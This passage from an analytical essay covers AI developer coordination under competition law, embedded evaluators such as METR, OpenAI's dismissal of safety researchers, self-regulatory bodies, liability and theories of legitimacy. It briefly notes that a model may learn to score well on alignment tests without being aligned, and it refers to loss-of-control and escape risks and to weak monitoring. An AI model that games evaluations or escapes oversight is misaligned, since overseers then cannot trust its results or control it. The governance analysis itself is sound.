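The exception has sometimes covered agreements that protect bystanders. Around the end of the 1990s, the makers of nearly all the washing machines sold in Europe agreed to stop making the least efficient ones. The Commission approved the agreement, although cheap models would disappear. It calculated that buyers would recover the extra cost through lower electricity bills, and that the environmental benefit to society was worth more than seven times that cost.

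In 2013, Dutch power companies planned to close five old coal-fired power stations as part of a national energy agreement. The Dutch competition authority estimated that this would cost electricity users about €75 million a year and that cleaner air would be worth only about €30 million. It counted no benefit from cutting the stations' carbon dioxide emissions, because the European cap on emissions would have let other companies emit the same amount instead. The authority therefore concluded that the plan would break competition law. An AI pause could fail in the same way if developers outside the agreement did the dangerous work themselves.

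The Commission's 2023 guidelines allow companies to count benefits to society as a whole from "sustainability" agreements, but only if the customers in the market largely overlap with the people who benefit, and the customers' own share of the benefit makes up for what they lose. It is unclear whether AI safety counts as sustainability. If it does, developers could argue that their customers, like everyone else, would suffer in a pandemic or a collapse of the internet. They would still have to produce a credible estimate of the danger, which is much harder than estimating a washing machine's electricity use.

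European companies can also rely on regulation, which American companies mostly cannot do. The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and complying with it is not collusion.

### Buyers and bystanders

American competition law mainly protects buyers and the rivalry that serves them, and European law goes only a little further. In the earlier example with a 2% risk of catastrophe, joint restraint saved the public an expected $4 trillion and cost it $500 billion. A judge who followed the engineers' case would count the higher prices and delayed products but not the $4 trillion, and so could forbid an agreement that made nearly everyone better off. In the version with no risk, where the members slowed down to collect $120 billion in higher prices, the judge would rightly stop them.

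Competition law also does little about the opposite error, competing too hard. If each developer separately decides to skip a month of testing to release first, none of them violates Section 1, however much danger they create together. In *Brunswick v. Pueblo Bowl-O-Mat* (1977), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff must have suffered the kind of harm the antitrust laws exist to prevent. Someone whose computers an AI agent had attacked might sue under other laws, but could not bring an antitrust claim on the ground that developers were competing too hard.

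The cases against the American and German carmakers are evidence that competition law can help bystanders. Most of the people who breathed the exhaust were not buying a car from the companies at the time, but the law helped them because the companies had agreed to compete less over safety. It would also help bystanders if AI developers agreed to limit their testing, but it fails them when the danger comes from competition itself.

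Buyers and bystanders also overlap more in AI than in engineering. More than a billion people use AI, so a rule that counted every benefit to users would count much of the benefit of preventing a global catastrophe. American courts could count some of that benefit by treating safety as part of a product's quality. But the engineers' case would still apply if the companies were really arguing that customers are safer when rivals don't compete.

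Judges have sensible reasons for refusing to hear that argument. Almost any industry could make it, and courts are poorly equipped to estimate the chance that an AI system will escape. The Supreme Court left exceptions to Congress, whose members can be voted out. This keeps a few companies from deciding in private how much danger and progress everyone else should get. If Congress does nothing, though, companies that can legally race may be barred from agreeing to stop.

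A catch limit agreed by the whalers would have raised the same legal problem if the Sherman Act had existed in their day. In 1997, four fishing companies that were racing each other to catch Pacific whiting off the US west coast asked the Justice Department whether they could divide the catch into fixed shares instead. The department said it did not intend to object. Regulators had already capped the total catch, so the agreement would end a wasteful race without reducing the supply of fish. AI developers could make a similar case for sharing out a limit on training or releases, but a government would have to set the limit first.

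## Ways to make developers answer to outsiders

If a government limited training or releases, someone would have to check that companies complied. Hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can now see what it is training. Several proposals would let outsiders, or people acting for them, look inside the companies, help write their rules or make them pay for harm. How well each would work depends a good deal on who pays these people and whether a company can dismiss them.

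### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Amodei wanted embedded evaluators to check whether a company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He said they should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication in private talks with evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

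According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), the labs sought this control until at least 5 October. OpenAI replied that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can say when the cuts are large. Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it approves reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work.

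Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first detailed arrangement on 15 October. The arrangement is with METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. Six METR employees now have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk team.

The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the terms on which Anthropic gave six people from METR, a third-party evaluator, internal access similar to an employee's. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the internal design of its models. It encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment. Anthropic cannot stop METR from publishing its risk analysis, but it can require METR to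 remove information in categories agreed beforehand, and it has the final say on what belongs in them. METR may tell readers how much access it had and whether it thought the removals were justified.

METR's reviews from before and after the deal give some idea of what outsiders get. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic cut nothing, although the review was fairly critical. The reviewers agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave little credit to the company's safeguards. After reading the unpublished version of Anthropic's report, they also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version implied.

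In November, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a sensible precaution if speed is dangerous, but it also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot tell how much each reason counted.

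On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the risk had been low but, unlike the company, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own early warning threshold by July. Under the safety frameworks of 2023 and 2024, each company had judged for itself whether it had reached a threshold. METR's review gave outsiders a second opinion, though they still had to take much of the reasoning on trust.

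Funding is less of a problem with METR than with Accenture, a consulting firm that Anthropic also chose as an evaluator. METR lives mostly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies or from frontier developers' employees, though it does use large amounts of free computing on the companies' models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic admits that a pooled fund or a government should do so. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but its evaluators presumably know that their employer would like another contract.

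An evaluator that takes no fee still depends on companies for access. METR acknowledges in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work relies on strong relationships with companies. This influenced the design of the exercise, which let companies leave silently, so an outsider reading the results would not know who had left. Anthropic's agreement is voluntary too, so the company could end it or decline to renew, though this would be embarrassing after so much publicity.

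The companies' worry about secrets could also make the evaluations less useful. One idea in the talks was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would prevent leaks but make the two companies hard to compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that evaluators' inconsistent methods already make results hard to compare, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

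Evaluators also lack an agreed standard to check companies against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that developers do not make structured claims about safety that anyone could cleanly verify. Good scores on alignment tests prove little, because a model may have learned in training to do well on them. Cotra works in evaluation herself, at METR, but was giving her own views.

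OpenAI had put less in place by early December, at least in public. It planned to let outside groups test its models during training, and under the White House accord it had until the end of the month to hire an external auditor. Anthropic had set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators, including how to fund them and keep them independent.

### Bank supervisors have a government behind them

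Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators is banking, where government supervisors work inside the largest banks. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf 2026), the media scholar Dave Karpf objects that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it, and that their monitoring works because it is backed by large fines. He thinks evaluators at Anthropic would have neither a government requirement nor fines to back them.

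Karpf also doubts that evaluators working alongside Anthropic's employees could stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the employees do, the money probably comes from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

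The comparison with Andersen fits Accenture better than METR. Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing, whereas Anthropic pays METR nothing. But the point about salaries applies to METR too, since an evaluator who hopes to join Anthropic later has a reason to go easy on it now.

The best answer to Karpf's main objection is that METR can tell the public when a company has crossed its own threshold, and customers, journalists and officials can act on that. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change, a power METR lacks, but the law keeps most of their findings secret. Voluntary access may also be a useful first step towards compulsory access, because evaluators can learn what they need to see before a legislature writes the requirements. Amodei now says a law should require embedded evaluators.

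Officials who have power over a company may not use it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. The supervisors had seen many of the problems but had been slow to force the bank to fix them.

Karpf is still right about the most important case, in which an evaluator finds that a company is about to train something very dangerous and the company disagrees. The evaluator could publish a warning but could not stop the training run. Publicity works on a company that cares about its reputation and has time to respond. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, was in much the same position at Peach Bottom until the regulator stepped in. Embedded evaluators can provide the knowledge a regulator would need, but someone else would have to penalize the company.

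### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn a lot from talking to a company's staff, and the company can fire those staff even if it cannot dismiss the evaluators. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gives both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

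OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI said about the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

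Both accounts could be partly true. An employee may talk to an evaluator as part of his job and still disclose something the company has good reason to protect. The public record does not establish that OpenAI fired anyone for raising a danger. But outsiders cannot check the company's account, because OpenAI considers the material they would need sensitive.

OpenAI was the employer, ran the investigation, and decided what counted as sensitive, so the case exposes a weakness in embedded evaluation regardless of who was right. A cautious employee who has read about it may well tell evaluators less. A company could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and letting someone it does not control decide disputed cases. Anthropic's advice to speak to METR as one would to a colleague is more encouraging than no advice, but it doesn't tell an employee what happens if she says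 too much.

Government supervisors have had similar disputes. In 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York fired Carmen Segarra, an examiner who worked inside Goldman Sachs. She said she was fired for refusing to soften a finding about conflicts of interest, but the New York Fed denied that this was the reason. A judge dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right.

### A self-regulatory organisation under a supervisor

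In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026), Harvard law student Mark Thomas proposes backing the companies' own rules with penalties. He would copy the self-regulatory organisations of American finance, which write and enforce rules for their members, but a government agency has to approve the rules and can change them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is his main model. Any firm that trades securities for the public must join, and more than 3,000 have. Their fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is nearly as large as that of its supervisor, the SEC. Most of FINRA's directors must come from outside the industry. Its staff examine members and can fine, suspend or ban them for life. A member can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

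FINRA submits major rule changes to the SEC, which invites public comment and usually decides within a few months. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas thinks this speed would suit AI, where a test may be out of date before a legislature finishes debating it.

In his version, Congress would create a new agency and require every developer above certain thresholds to join a supervised body. The Frontier Model Forum could become that body. Each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by the agency, and members' fees would pay for staff at market salaries. For example, if a model scored above a set level on a test for biological danger, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without completing them, the Forum could suspend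 the model and impose a fine, and the agency could sue if the Forum did nothing.

Compulsory membership is the best feature of this plan. A careful company would no longer lose business to a rival that skipped the tests, and fear of that loss is what drives companies to race in the race models. Compulsory membership would also solve the antitrust problem for any rule the agency approved. Unlike an embedded evaluator, the body would not depend on a company's invitation.

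The record of self-regulation in finance is mixed. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many popular Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. Prices moved in eighths at the time, so this habit kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, and investors paid it. The SEC found that dealers had harassed or refused to trade with colleagues who offered better prices. This was a norm in Ellickson's sense, and it made the dealers money. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police them but had failed to stop the practice.

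Two academics could expose the dealers because the prices were public. An AI body would need to publish something similar, such as every member's test results, or outsiders would have to trust it. Thomas writes that the SEC responded to the scandal by requiring more varied boards, with seats for the public. FINRA added an office for whistleblowers after Bernard Madoff, a former chairman of Nasdaq, turned out to have run an enormous fraud. But a second layer of supervision did not protect Madoff's victims, even though the SEC had received detailed warnings about him for years.

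Suspending or expelling a member would also be much harder in AI than in finance. FINRA has 3,000 members and can expel one with little notice outside the trade, while an AI body would have about a dozen, several of them among the richest companies in the world. Thomas accepts that so few members would concentrate power, and asks for strong independent directors and an agency willing to intervene. He adds, fairly, that a small group is easier for the agency and the public to watch. Courts might also limit the body's power to expel members. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling a firm until the SEC had reviewed the decision.

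The fast track for minor changes would allow public comment only after a change had taken effect, but even a small adjustment to a test could let a dangerous model pass. It would be safer to let the body tighten its rules immediately and require approval before it loosens them.

### Strings attached to permission

Congress might prefer to let the companies coordinate without creating a new regulator, but critics fear that this would remove one of the few checks the companies already face. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout complains that AI companies have asked for immunity from collusion laws, a regulator of their own, and federal law that overrides state laws. In her view, all these requests would free them from ordinary law.

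Section 708 of the US Defense Production Act already lets competitors, under strict conditions, make a voluntary agreement to help with national defence, and gives them a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under it. The attorney general must first find that no agreement less harmful to competition would achieve the purpose. An official chairs the meetings where the companies draft the agreement, interested outsiders can usually attend, and the government keeps a transcript. The agreement expires after five years unless officials renew it. In 2020 the government used this section to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

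A similar permission for AI could have five conditions:

- **A public record.** Outsiders could see what the companies agreed and why. Officials would have to keep some details secret, such as instructions for making a weapon, but could publish the decision itself.
- **Outside members.** Independent scientists and people who speak for the public would attend and vote. The companies should not choose them, or they would face the same pressure as a paid evaluator.
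- **Open entry.** Any developer that met published safety criteria could join on equal terms, which would meet part of Gomez's complaint on behalf of Cohere.
- **Narrow scope.** The permission would cover named dangers and named kinds of restraint, and would exclude prices, customers and sales plans.
- **An expiry date.** The companies would have to show again that they needed the permission.

An article in Lawfare suggested that Congress copy the antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyberattacks. That 2015 law is suitably narrow, since it covers the exchange of information about threats but still bars companies from fixing prices or dividing up markets. Its drawback was an expiry date. Congress was busy with a budget dispute when the law lapsed on 30 September 2025, and did not revive it until November.

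An expiry date can also weaken a pause. If every company knows the agreement will end on a certain day, each can prepare to race the day after, and cooperation may start to fail before the agreement ends, as it does near the last round of a repeated game. Officials could reduce this problem by deciding on renewal well in advance and basing the decision on evidence about the danger.

Hanley and Rao would prefer no exemption, and they offer their own structure for safety talks as a stopgap until the federal government provides real leadership. Without an exemption, subscribers and state attorneys general could still sue if the talks strayed from safety to release dates. They would need little public money, and the companies can't dismiss them. But they would mainly protect buyers, and talks without legal protection could hardly produce a binding pause. For shared warnings and joint tests, which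 Felstead expects to be lawful in most cases, the stopgap looks like the better choice.

### Lawsuits after the harm

A person harmed by an AI system doesn't need permission from developers or an agency to sue. The company being sued pays if it loses, and it doesn't choose the judge. The court can also force it to hand over internal documents, so outsiders sometimes learn more from a lawsuit than from years of voluntary reports.

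Several proposals would weaken this check in return for better behaviour. Thomas describes a Californian bill, SB 813, that would give developers some protection from liability if a licensed private organisation had verified their systems. A related idea, which its supporters call private governance, would shield any company that joined a certified private body. But Amodei would keep companies liable for carelessness even if they followed the safety rules.

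Amodei's position is better for outsiders, which is notable coming from a developer. Safety rules for AI will be incomplete for years, and a company usually discovers a new danger before the regulator does. If compliance were a complete defence, the company would have little legal reason to act on what it knew. Supporters of a shield argue that developers will not volunteer for strict checks unless they get something in return. That is a reason to let courts treat compliance as evidence of care, without barring the suit.

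Liability still fails for harms larger than a company's assets, as Shavell showed. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). A court would add punitive damages when a small accident revealed that a company had also risked a catastrophe. Suppose that some careless practice has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster that nobody could pay for. The expected cost of the disaster is $1 billion. A court can collect money only after the minor accident, so it would have to charge

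$1 billion ÷ 0.1 = $10 billion

in punitive damages each time the accident happened. A large developer could pay that, and would have a reason to abandon the practice before anyone was badly hurt. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is the sort of near miss that Weil's rule might cover.

Thomas objects that legislators or judges would have to define a near miss and set the damages, and that AI changes too fast for them to keep up. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, which may be the larger difficulty. He adds that liability does nothing about the race between companies. That seems too harsh, since a company gains no advantage from carelessness if it and its rivals must each pay for their own, at least if it can afford to pay.

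Insurers could add some pressure, but not much on frontier developers. Thomas notes that private insurers together offer nuclear plants only $500 million of cover, less than the cover for a single airliner. In cybersecurity, insurers eventually made their customers safer by insisting on basic precautions such as prompt software updates, but frontier developers presumably take those precautions already.

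### Protection for people who speak up

Lawsuits and regulators both depend on someone knowing what happened. Engineers at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant told the regulator that operators were sleeping on duty. Staff at AI developers are in a similar position, and many of them have more to lose because much of their pay is in company shares.

California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees whose job is to deal with serious safety risks. A developer may not punish them for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to colleagues with the power to investigate or correct it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel inside the company. But the law's protection against punishment does not cover reports to private evaluators such as METR.

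Adding embedded evaluators to the list would be a simple way to close that gap, and would be little burden to a company that had already promised them employee-like access. The law could still let companies punish staff who gave evaluators material unrelated to safety. In a case like the one at OpenAI, a court or an agency could decide whether the information was relevant, so the public would not have to choose between two accounts.

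Legal protection doesn't replace a whistleblower's lost income. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases that their information makes possible. A similar reward for AI would work only if an AI regulator had fines to collect. It might also tempt people to let a small problem grow in order to collect a larger reward, so the regulator should pay less to those who delayed.

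### Which outsiders each device protects

| Device | Outsiders it protects best | Outsiders it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | People in danger from a model that is still in training | People whose harms nobody has asked the evaluators to study |
| Supervised self-regulatory organisation | Everyone at risk from a danger that the rules name | Workers, artists and others whose losses fall outside its remit |
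| Conditions on permission to coordinate | Customers and newcomers to the market | Bystanders, unless the outside members speak for them |
| Liability | Victims who can show who harmed them | Victims of a disaster too large to pay for |
| Whistleblower protection | People in danger from something that staff know about | People in danger from something that staff have not noticed |

Embedded evaluators and a supervised body would help most with catastrophic risk, because both can act before harm occurs. They would do little for someone who loses a job or finds a fake sexual image of herself online. Thomas deliberately leaves job losses and copyright out of his plan, and METR concentrates on loss of control. The person in the fake image can sue if the law where she lives allows it, but the worker usually has to rely on ordinary politics, because losing work to a better machine is not a legal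 injury.

People outside the United States have the least protection. An American supervised body would answer to an American agency, and foreign victims may struggle to get a case into an American court. The European Union has some leverage through its AI Act, and it pays METR for advice on how to assess loss-of-control risks. Most governments have neither, although a pandemic or a runaway AI system would threaten their people too.

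## Whether self-enforced restraint is legitimate

Evaluators, lawsuits and supervisors can make developers' restraint more useful to outsiders, but whether a few companies have any right to decide how much risk everyone else should run is a separate question. A norm might make the whole world safer even if its makers had no right to impose it.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two senses of legitimacy in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006). An institution is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it actually has that right. By ruling, they mean making rules and trying to get people to comply by penalizing disobedience or rewarding obedience. Public praise for a slowdown would be evidence only of sociological legitimacy. The rest of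 this section concerns normative legitimacy.

### Restraining oneself and binding others

A company that decides not to build a model does not rule anyone in this sense, because it gives no orders and punishes no one. People do not need permission to refrain from endangering others. A company begins to rule when it binds its rivals, shuts out newcomers or sets the pace for the whole industry, and it then owes a justification to the people it binds.

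The objection that nobody elected these companies to slow AI down also counts against their racing to build it. A developer that builds a dangerous system exposes people who never agreed to the danger, so going ahead needs a justification more than stopping does.

A voluntary pause that delays medicines is a harder case. Suppose a company's model would help researchers finish a drug six months sooner, and the drug would save 10,000 lives a year. If the company holds the model back for six months of testing, about 5,000 people die who would otherwise have lived, and nobody asked them. But the company has not taken away anything they were entitled to. Buchanan and Keohane warn against "duty dumping", or assuming that an institution has a duty to provide something just because it could and nobody else is doing so. The company may still have decided badly, especially if it was testing for a very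 small risk, but a bad decision about its own work is different from using power over other people.

Small changes to the example make a large difference. If the company also used a patent to stop another laboratory from finishing the drug, it would block the patients' other route to treatment. If every company with a similar model agreed to withhold it, the patients would have no alternative. If a hospital already relied on the model, withdrawing it without warning would betray the trust the company had invited. Even in the original case, a decent company would look for a narrower restraint, such as letting medical researchers use the model under supervision.

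The way members enforce a norm can also wrong outsiders. In Shasta County, the rancher who broke the rule was the one who lost his cattle. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms enforce restraint by threatening to go back to racing, and outsiders who had done nothing would bear much of that punishment. A company that threatens to race unless its rivals slow down risks the public's safety to influence them. A norm that relied on fines, public criticism and the loss of shared information would be easier to defend, because those penalties do not endanger outsiders.

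Most of what developers have done or proposed takes one of four forms:

- a single company's own safety policy
- outside evaluators whom several companies share
- a mutual agreement to slow down
- a committee of companies that writes safety thresholds

Suppose the committee's thresholds bind everyone because cloud providers refuse computing power to any developer that does not meet the thresholds. Philosophers and political scientists have proposed several standards of legitimacy, mostly for governments, that could also apply here.

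### Good results

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes two grounds for a democratic government to claim obedience. Input legitimacy, or "government by the people", comes from responding to what the governed want. Output legitimacy, or "government for the people", comes from solving their common problems effectively. Developers who slowed down together could claim output legitimacy on the grounds that they kept people safe, even though nobody elected them.

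Good results alone would not meet Scharpf's standard, however. Scharpf (2003) explains in *Problem-Solving Effectiveness and Democratic Accountability in the EU* that institutions must also protect the common good against the self-interest of those who govern and against special interests looking for easy profits. Democracies use independent courts, bills of rights and divided powers for this purpose. In the threshold model, R, the extra money from higher prices, is such a profit. If nothing stopped the companies from slowing down for the money, a slowdown that happened to make people safer would still lack output legitimacy.

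Central banks set interest rates without asking voters, but legislation normally specifies a central bank's purpose and the means it may use, and a legislature can overturn its choices or end its independence. No legislature has given a committee of AI companies its purpose, so central banks are a weak precedent for one. Scharpf adds that policies need a stronger justification when they affect people's lives, liberty or property, and that strength in one kind of legitimacy cannot fully make up for weakness in the other. A threshold for acceptable catastrophic risk affects everybody's life, so good engineering would not be enough to justify it.

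Government "for the people" also raises the question of which people it has to serve. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (1998), Scharpf gives the example of Germany's central bank, whose interest rates could affect unemployment in France, though nobody there had authorized them. Developers are a more extreme case. On Ellickson's hypothesis, their norms would serve the common interest of the group, which is a sort of output legitimacy towards members, but almost everyone at risk is outside the group.

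The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argues that an authority is normally justified if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment (his "normal justification thesis", discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority*, 2004). Suppose a developer has good reason not to release a model that could help someone make a virus. Its engineers are proud of the model and short of time, while an evaluator has tested a dozen others like it. The developer would probably act better on that reason by accepting the evaluator's judgment, even when it disagrees. The developer's reasons include moral ones, so the evaluator's authority could be justified even if obeying costs the company money.

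This is a good argument for shared evaluators. It also supports a mutual agreement to some extent, because each company may have reason to avoid a race that it cannot stop alone. The argument is weaker for the committee, which might know better than Cohere how to test for biological danger, and so have authority over Cohere on that subject, but have no special insight into how fast AI should advance. Its members would also have a financial interest in the answer.

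Several critics say that Raz leaves out what is special about democracy. Scott Hershovitz makes this case in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that the authority of democratic decisions cannot rest entirely on how sound they tend to be. If Congress and a committee of companies were equally expert and chose the same threshold, Raz's test would give both about the same authority over developers. Many people would feel that only Congress had a right to choose. Another common objection is that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or community membership could create one.

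A more basic problem with Raz's test concerns outsiders. A safety threshold binds developers, not the people who would die if it were too lax. Even if the test shows that a developer ought to obey the threshold, it cannot show that developers were entitled to choose it for everyone else.

### A say for everyone affected

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it, which gives outsiders a claim of their own. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl applied the principle to governments, and many later writers extend it to companies, charities and even individuals.

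Fung and Gray illustrate this with Neal Stephenson's novel *Termination Shock*, in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. Some countries get a milder climate and others get worse storms, but the people harmed have no vote in Texas or anywhere else that could stop him. Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected should have a say. An AI developer that decides to train a dangerous model is in much the same position as the billionaire.

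The political philosopher Robert Goodin takes the principle furthest. He concluded in 2007 that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might possibly affect them. He reasoned that we can't choose the voters by waiting to see whom a decision affects, because that depends on which option wins, which depends partly on who votes. He later explained in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* why voting by territory used to make sense. Neighbours tend to deal with each other more often, more deeply, on more subjects and with more certainty, which gave them a reason to decide things together. Distance was only a rough guide to these features. Now that people can strongly affect others far away, he sees no good reason to keep the vote within national borders.

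Some of Goodin's features fit AI better than others. Many people use AI every day for all sorts of purposes. An AI catastrophe would be a single event that might never happen, so it ranks low on frequency and certainty, but its effects could be extremely deep. Goodin allows that a single unlikely event can matter more to someone than years of routine dealings.

Giving everyone a vote on everything is impractical, and *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* also objects on theoretical grounds. It accepts that Goodin's broad reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but concludes that the principle can then no longer be used to decide who belongs in which electorate, which was its original purpose. *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered* (Hultin Rosenberg, 2020) offers a narrower version, which includes only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state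 has the legal authority and the capacity to take. Applied to companies, this version would not exempt developers, who can hardly call pandemics and loss of control unforeseeable when their own safety frameworks name them as dangers.

The principle of consulting everyone a decision affects would require the company in the drug example to consult the patients before declining to release its own model. By the same logic, the billionaire in the novel would have needed the world's approval not to build his gun, since some countries would have gained from a cooler planet. That seems wrong. A more sensible version would cover decisions that endanger people or take away their alternatives, and exclude decisions not to help.

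People can also have a say without a vote. Fung and Gray mention the right to speak at a public hearing, and rules that require decision-makers to review how they affect people. These weaker forms would suit a safety threshold, where the public has a large stake but little technical knowledge. Goodin himself says that the principle settles only who should vote on matters that ought to go to a vote, so it leaves open whether a laboratory test is one of them. A public body could hear from the public, decide how much risk is acceptable, and leave the experts to design the test.

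### Living at someone else's mercy

The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the developers' position even if they always behaved well. In the usual example, a slave has a kind master who never interferes with him. The slave is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he chose. Pettit calls this condition domination. For him, being free means that nobody has uncontrolled power over you, however gently they use it.

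Governments are powerful too, but Pettit argues in *On the People's Terms* that state coercion need not dominate citizens if they share control equally over the people in power. Citizens must be able to contest decisions and have a real chance of changing them. Someone who loses under such a system can put an unwelcome decision down to bad luck rather than the will of a master.

On this view, a company's own safety policy wrongs nobody, but it does not free anyone from depending on the company's goodwill. When OpenAI and Anthropic loosened their safety promises, outsiders could complain but had no reliable way to reverse either decision. Their safety depended on the companies' goodwill both before and after the changes. The objection is to the companies' power to create the danger, and abolishing their safety policies would only make matters worse.

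Evaluators would reduce this dependence somewhat, because people can only contest what they know about. A mutual agreement to slow down might make people safer, but they would be just as dependent on the companies, which could end it whenever they liked. The committee would also make start-ups dependent on their competitors, who could take away a start-up's computing power under the committee's threshold. This would be true even if the threshold was sensible and they applied it fairly. Gomez's complaint on behalf of Cohere is partly about this kind of dependence.

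Pettit's ideal may be too demanding. Any large enough group of citizens could unite against a neighbour, so critics doubt that institutions could ever remove domination completely. But institutions can still reduce it a good deal. A right of appeal to an independent tribunal would leave the start-up with less to fear from the committee, though some risk of abuse would remain.

### A standard for institutions without voters

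Buchanan and Keohane designed their standard for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for the world although there is no world electorate. They do not require such a body to be fully just, because people disagree about what justice demands and insisting on it would leave the world without institutions that could improve matters. They also think that approval by governments is not enough, since many governments abuse their own citizens. Keohane later adapted the standard to places that lack both strong government and genuine democratic publics, so it seems reasonable to try it on companies.

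They start with three substantive criteria:

- **Minimal moral acceptability.** The institution must not persist in violating the least controversial human rights, including the right to physical security. A committee that knowingly accepted a substantial chance of mass deaths would arguably fail, however carefully it had calculated the chance.
- **Comparative benefit.** It must provide something that people could not otherwise get, and do so about as well as any feasible alternative. An agreement to slow down might easily be better than a race, but much worse than a law that Congress was ready to pass.
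- **Institutional integrity.** Its conduct must not differ grossly from the goals and procedures it professes. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the United Nations' Oil-for-Food Program, which let Iraq sell oil to pay for food. More than half the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks.

The integrity test is hard to apply to safety promises. Buchanan and Keohane want institutions to be able to revise their goals, and Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave reasons, which is better than breaking a promise in secret. But if developers repeatedly drop promises when they become hard to keep, outsiders will be right to doubt the next one.

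Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution meets these criteria, because insiders have the information. Buchanan and Keohane therefore emphasize transparency and accountability. They compare the public to the buyer of a used car. If the seller will not let a mechanic look at the car, the buyer can assume something is wrong with it. In the same way, an institution that persistently withholds the information needed to judge it creates a presumption that it is illegitimate.

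This presumption can be rebutted. Anthropic may have had good enough reason to cut parts of METR's November assessment, because it feared helping other developers move faster, and letting METR comment on the cuts was a reasonable way to defend them. A committee that published a threshold but withheld both its evidence and its reasoning would have less excuse.

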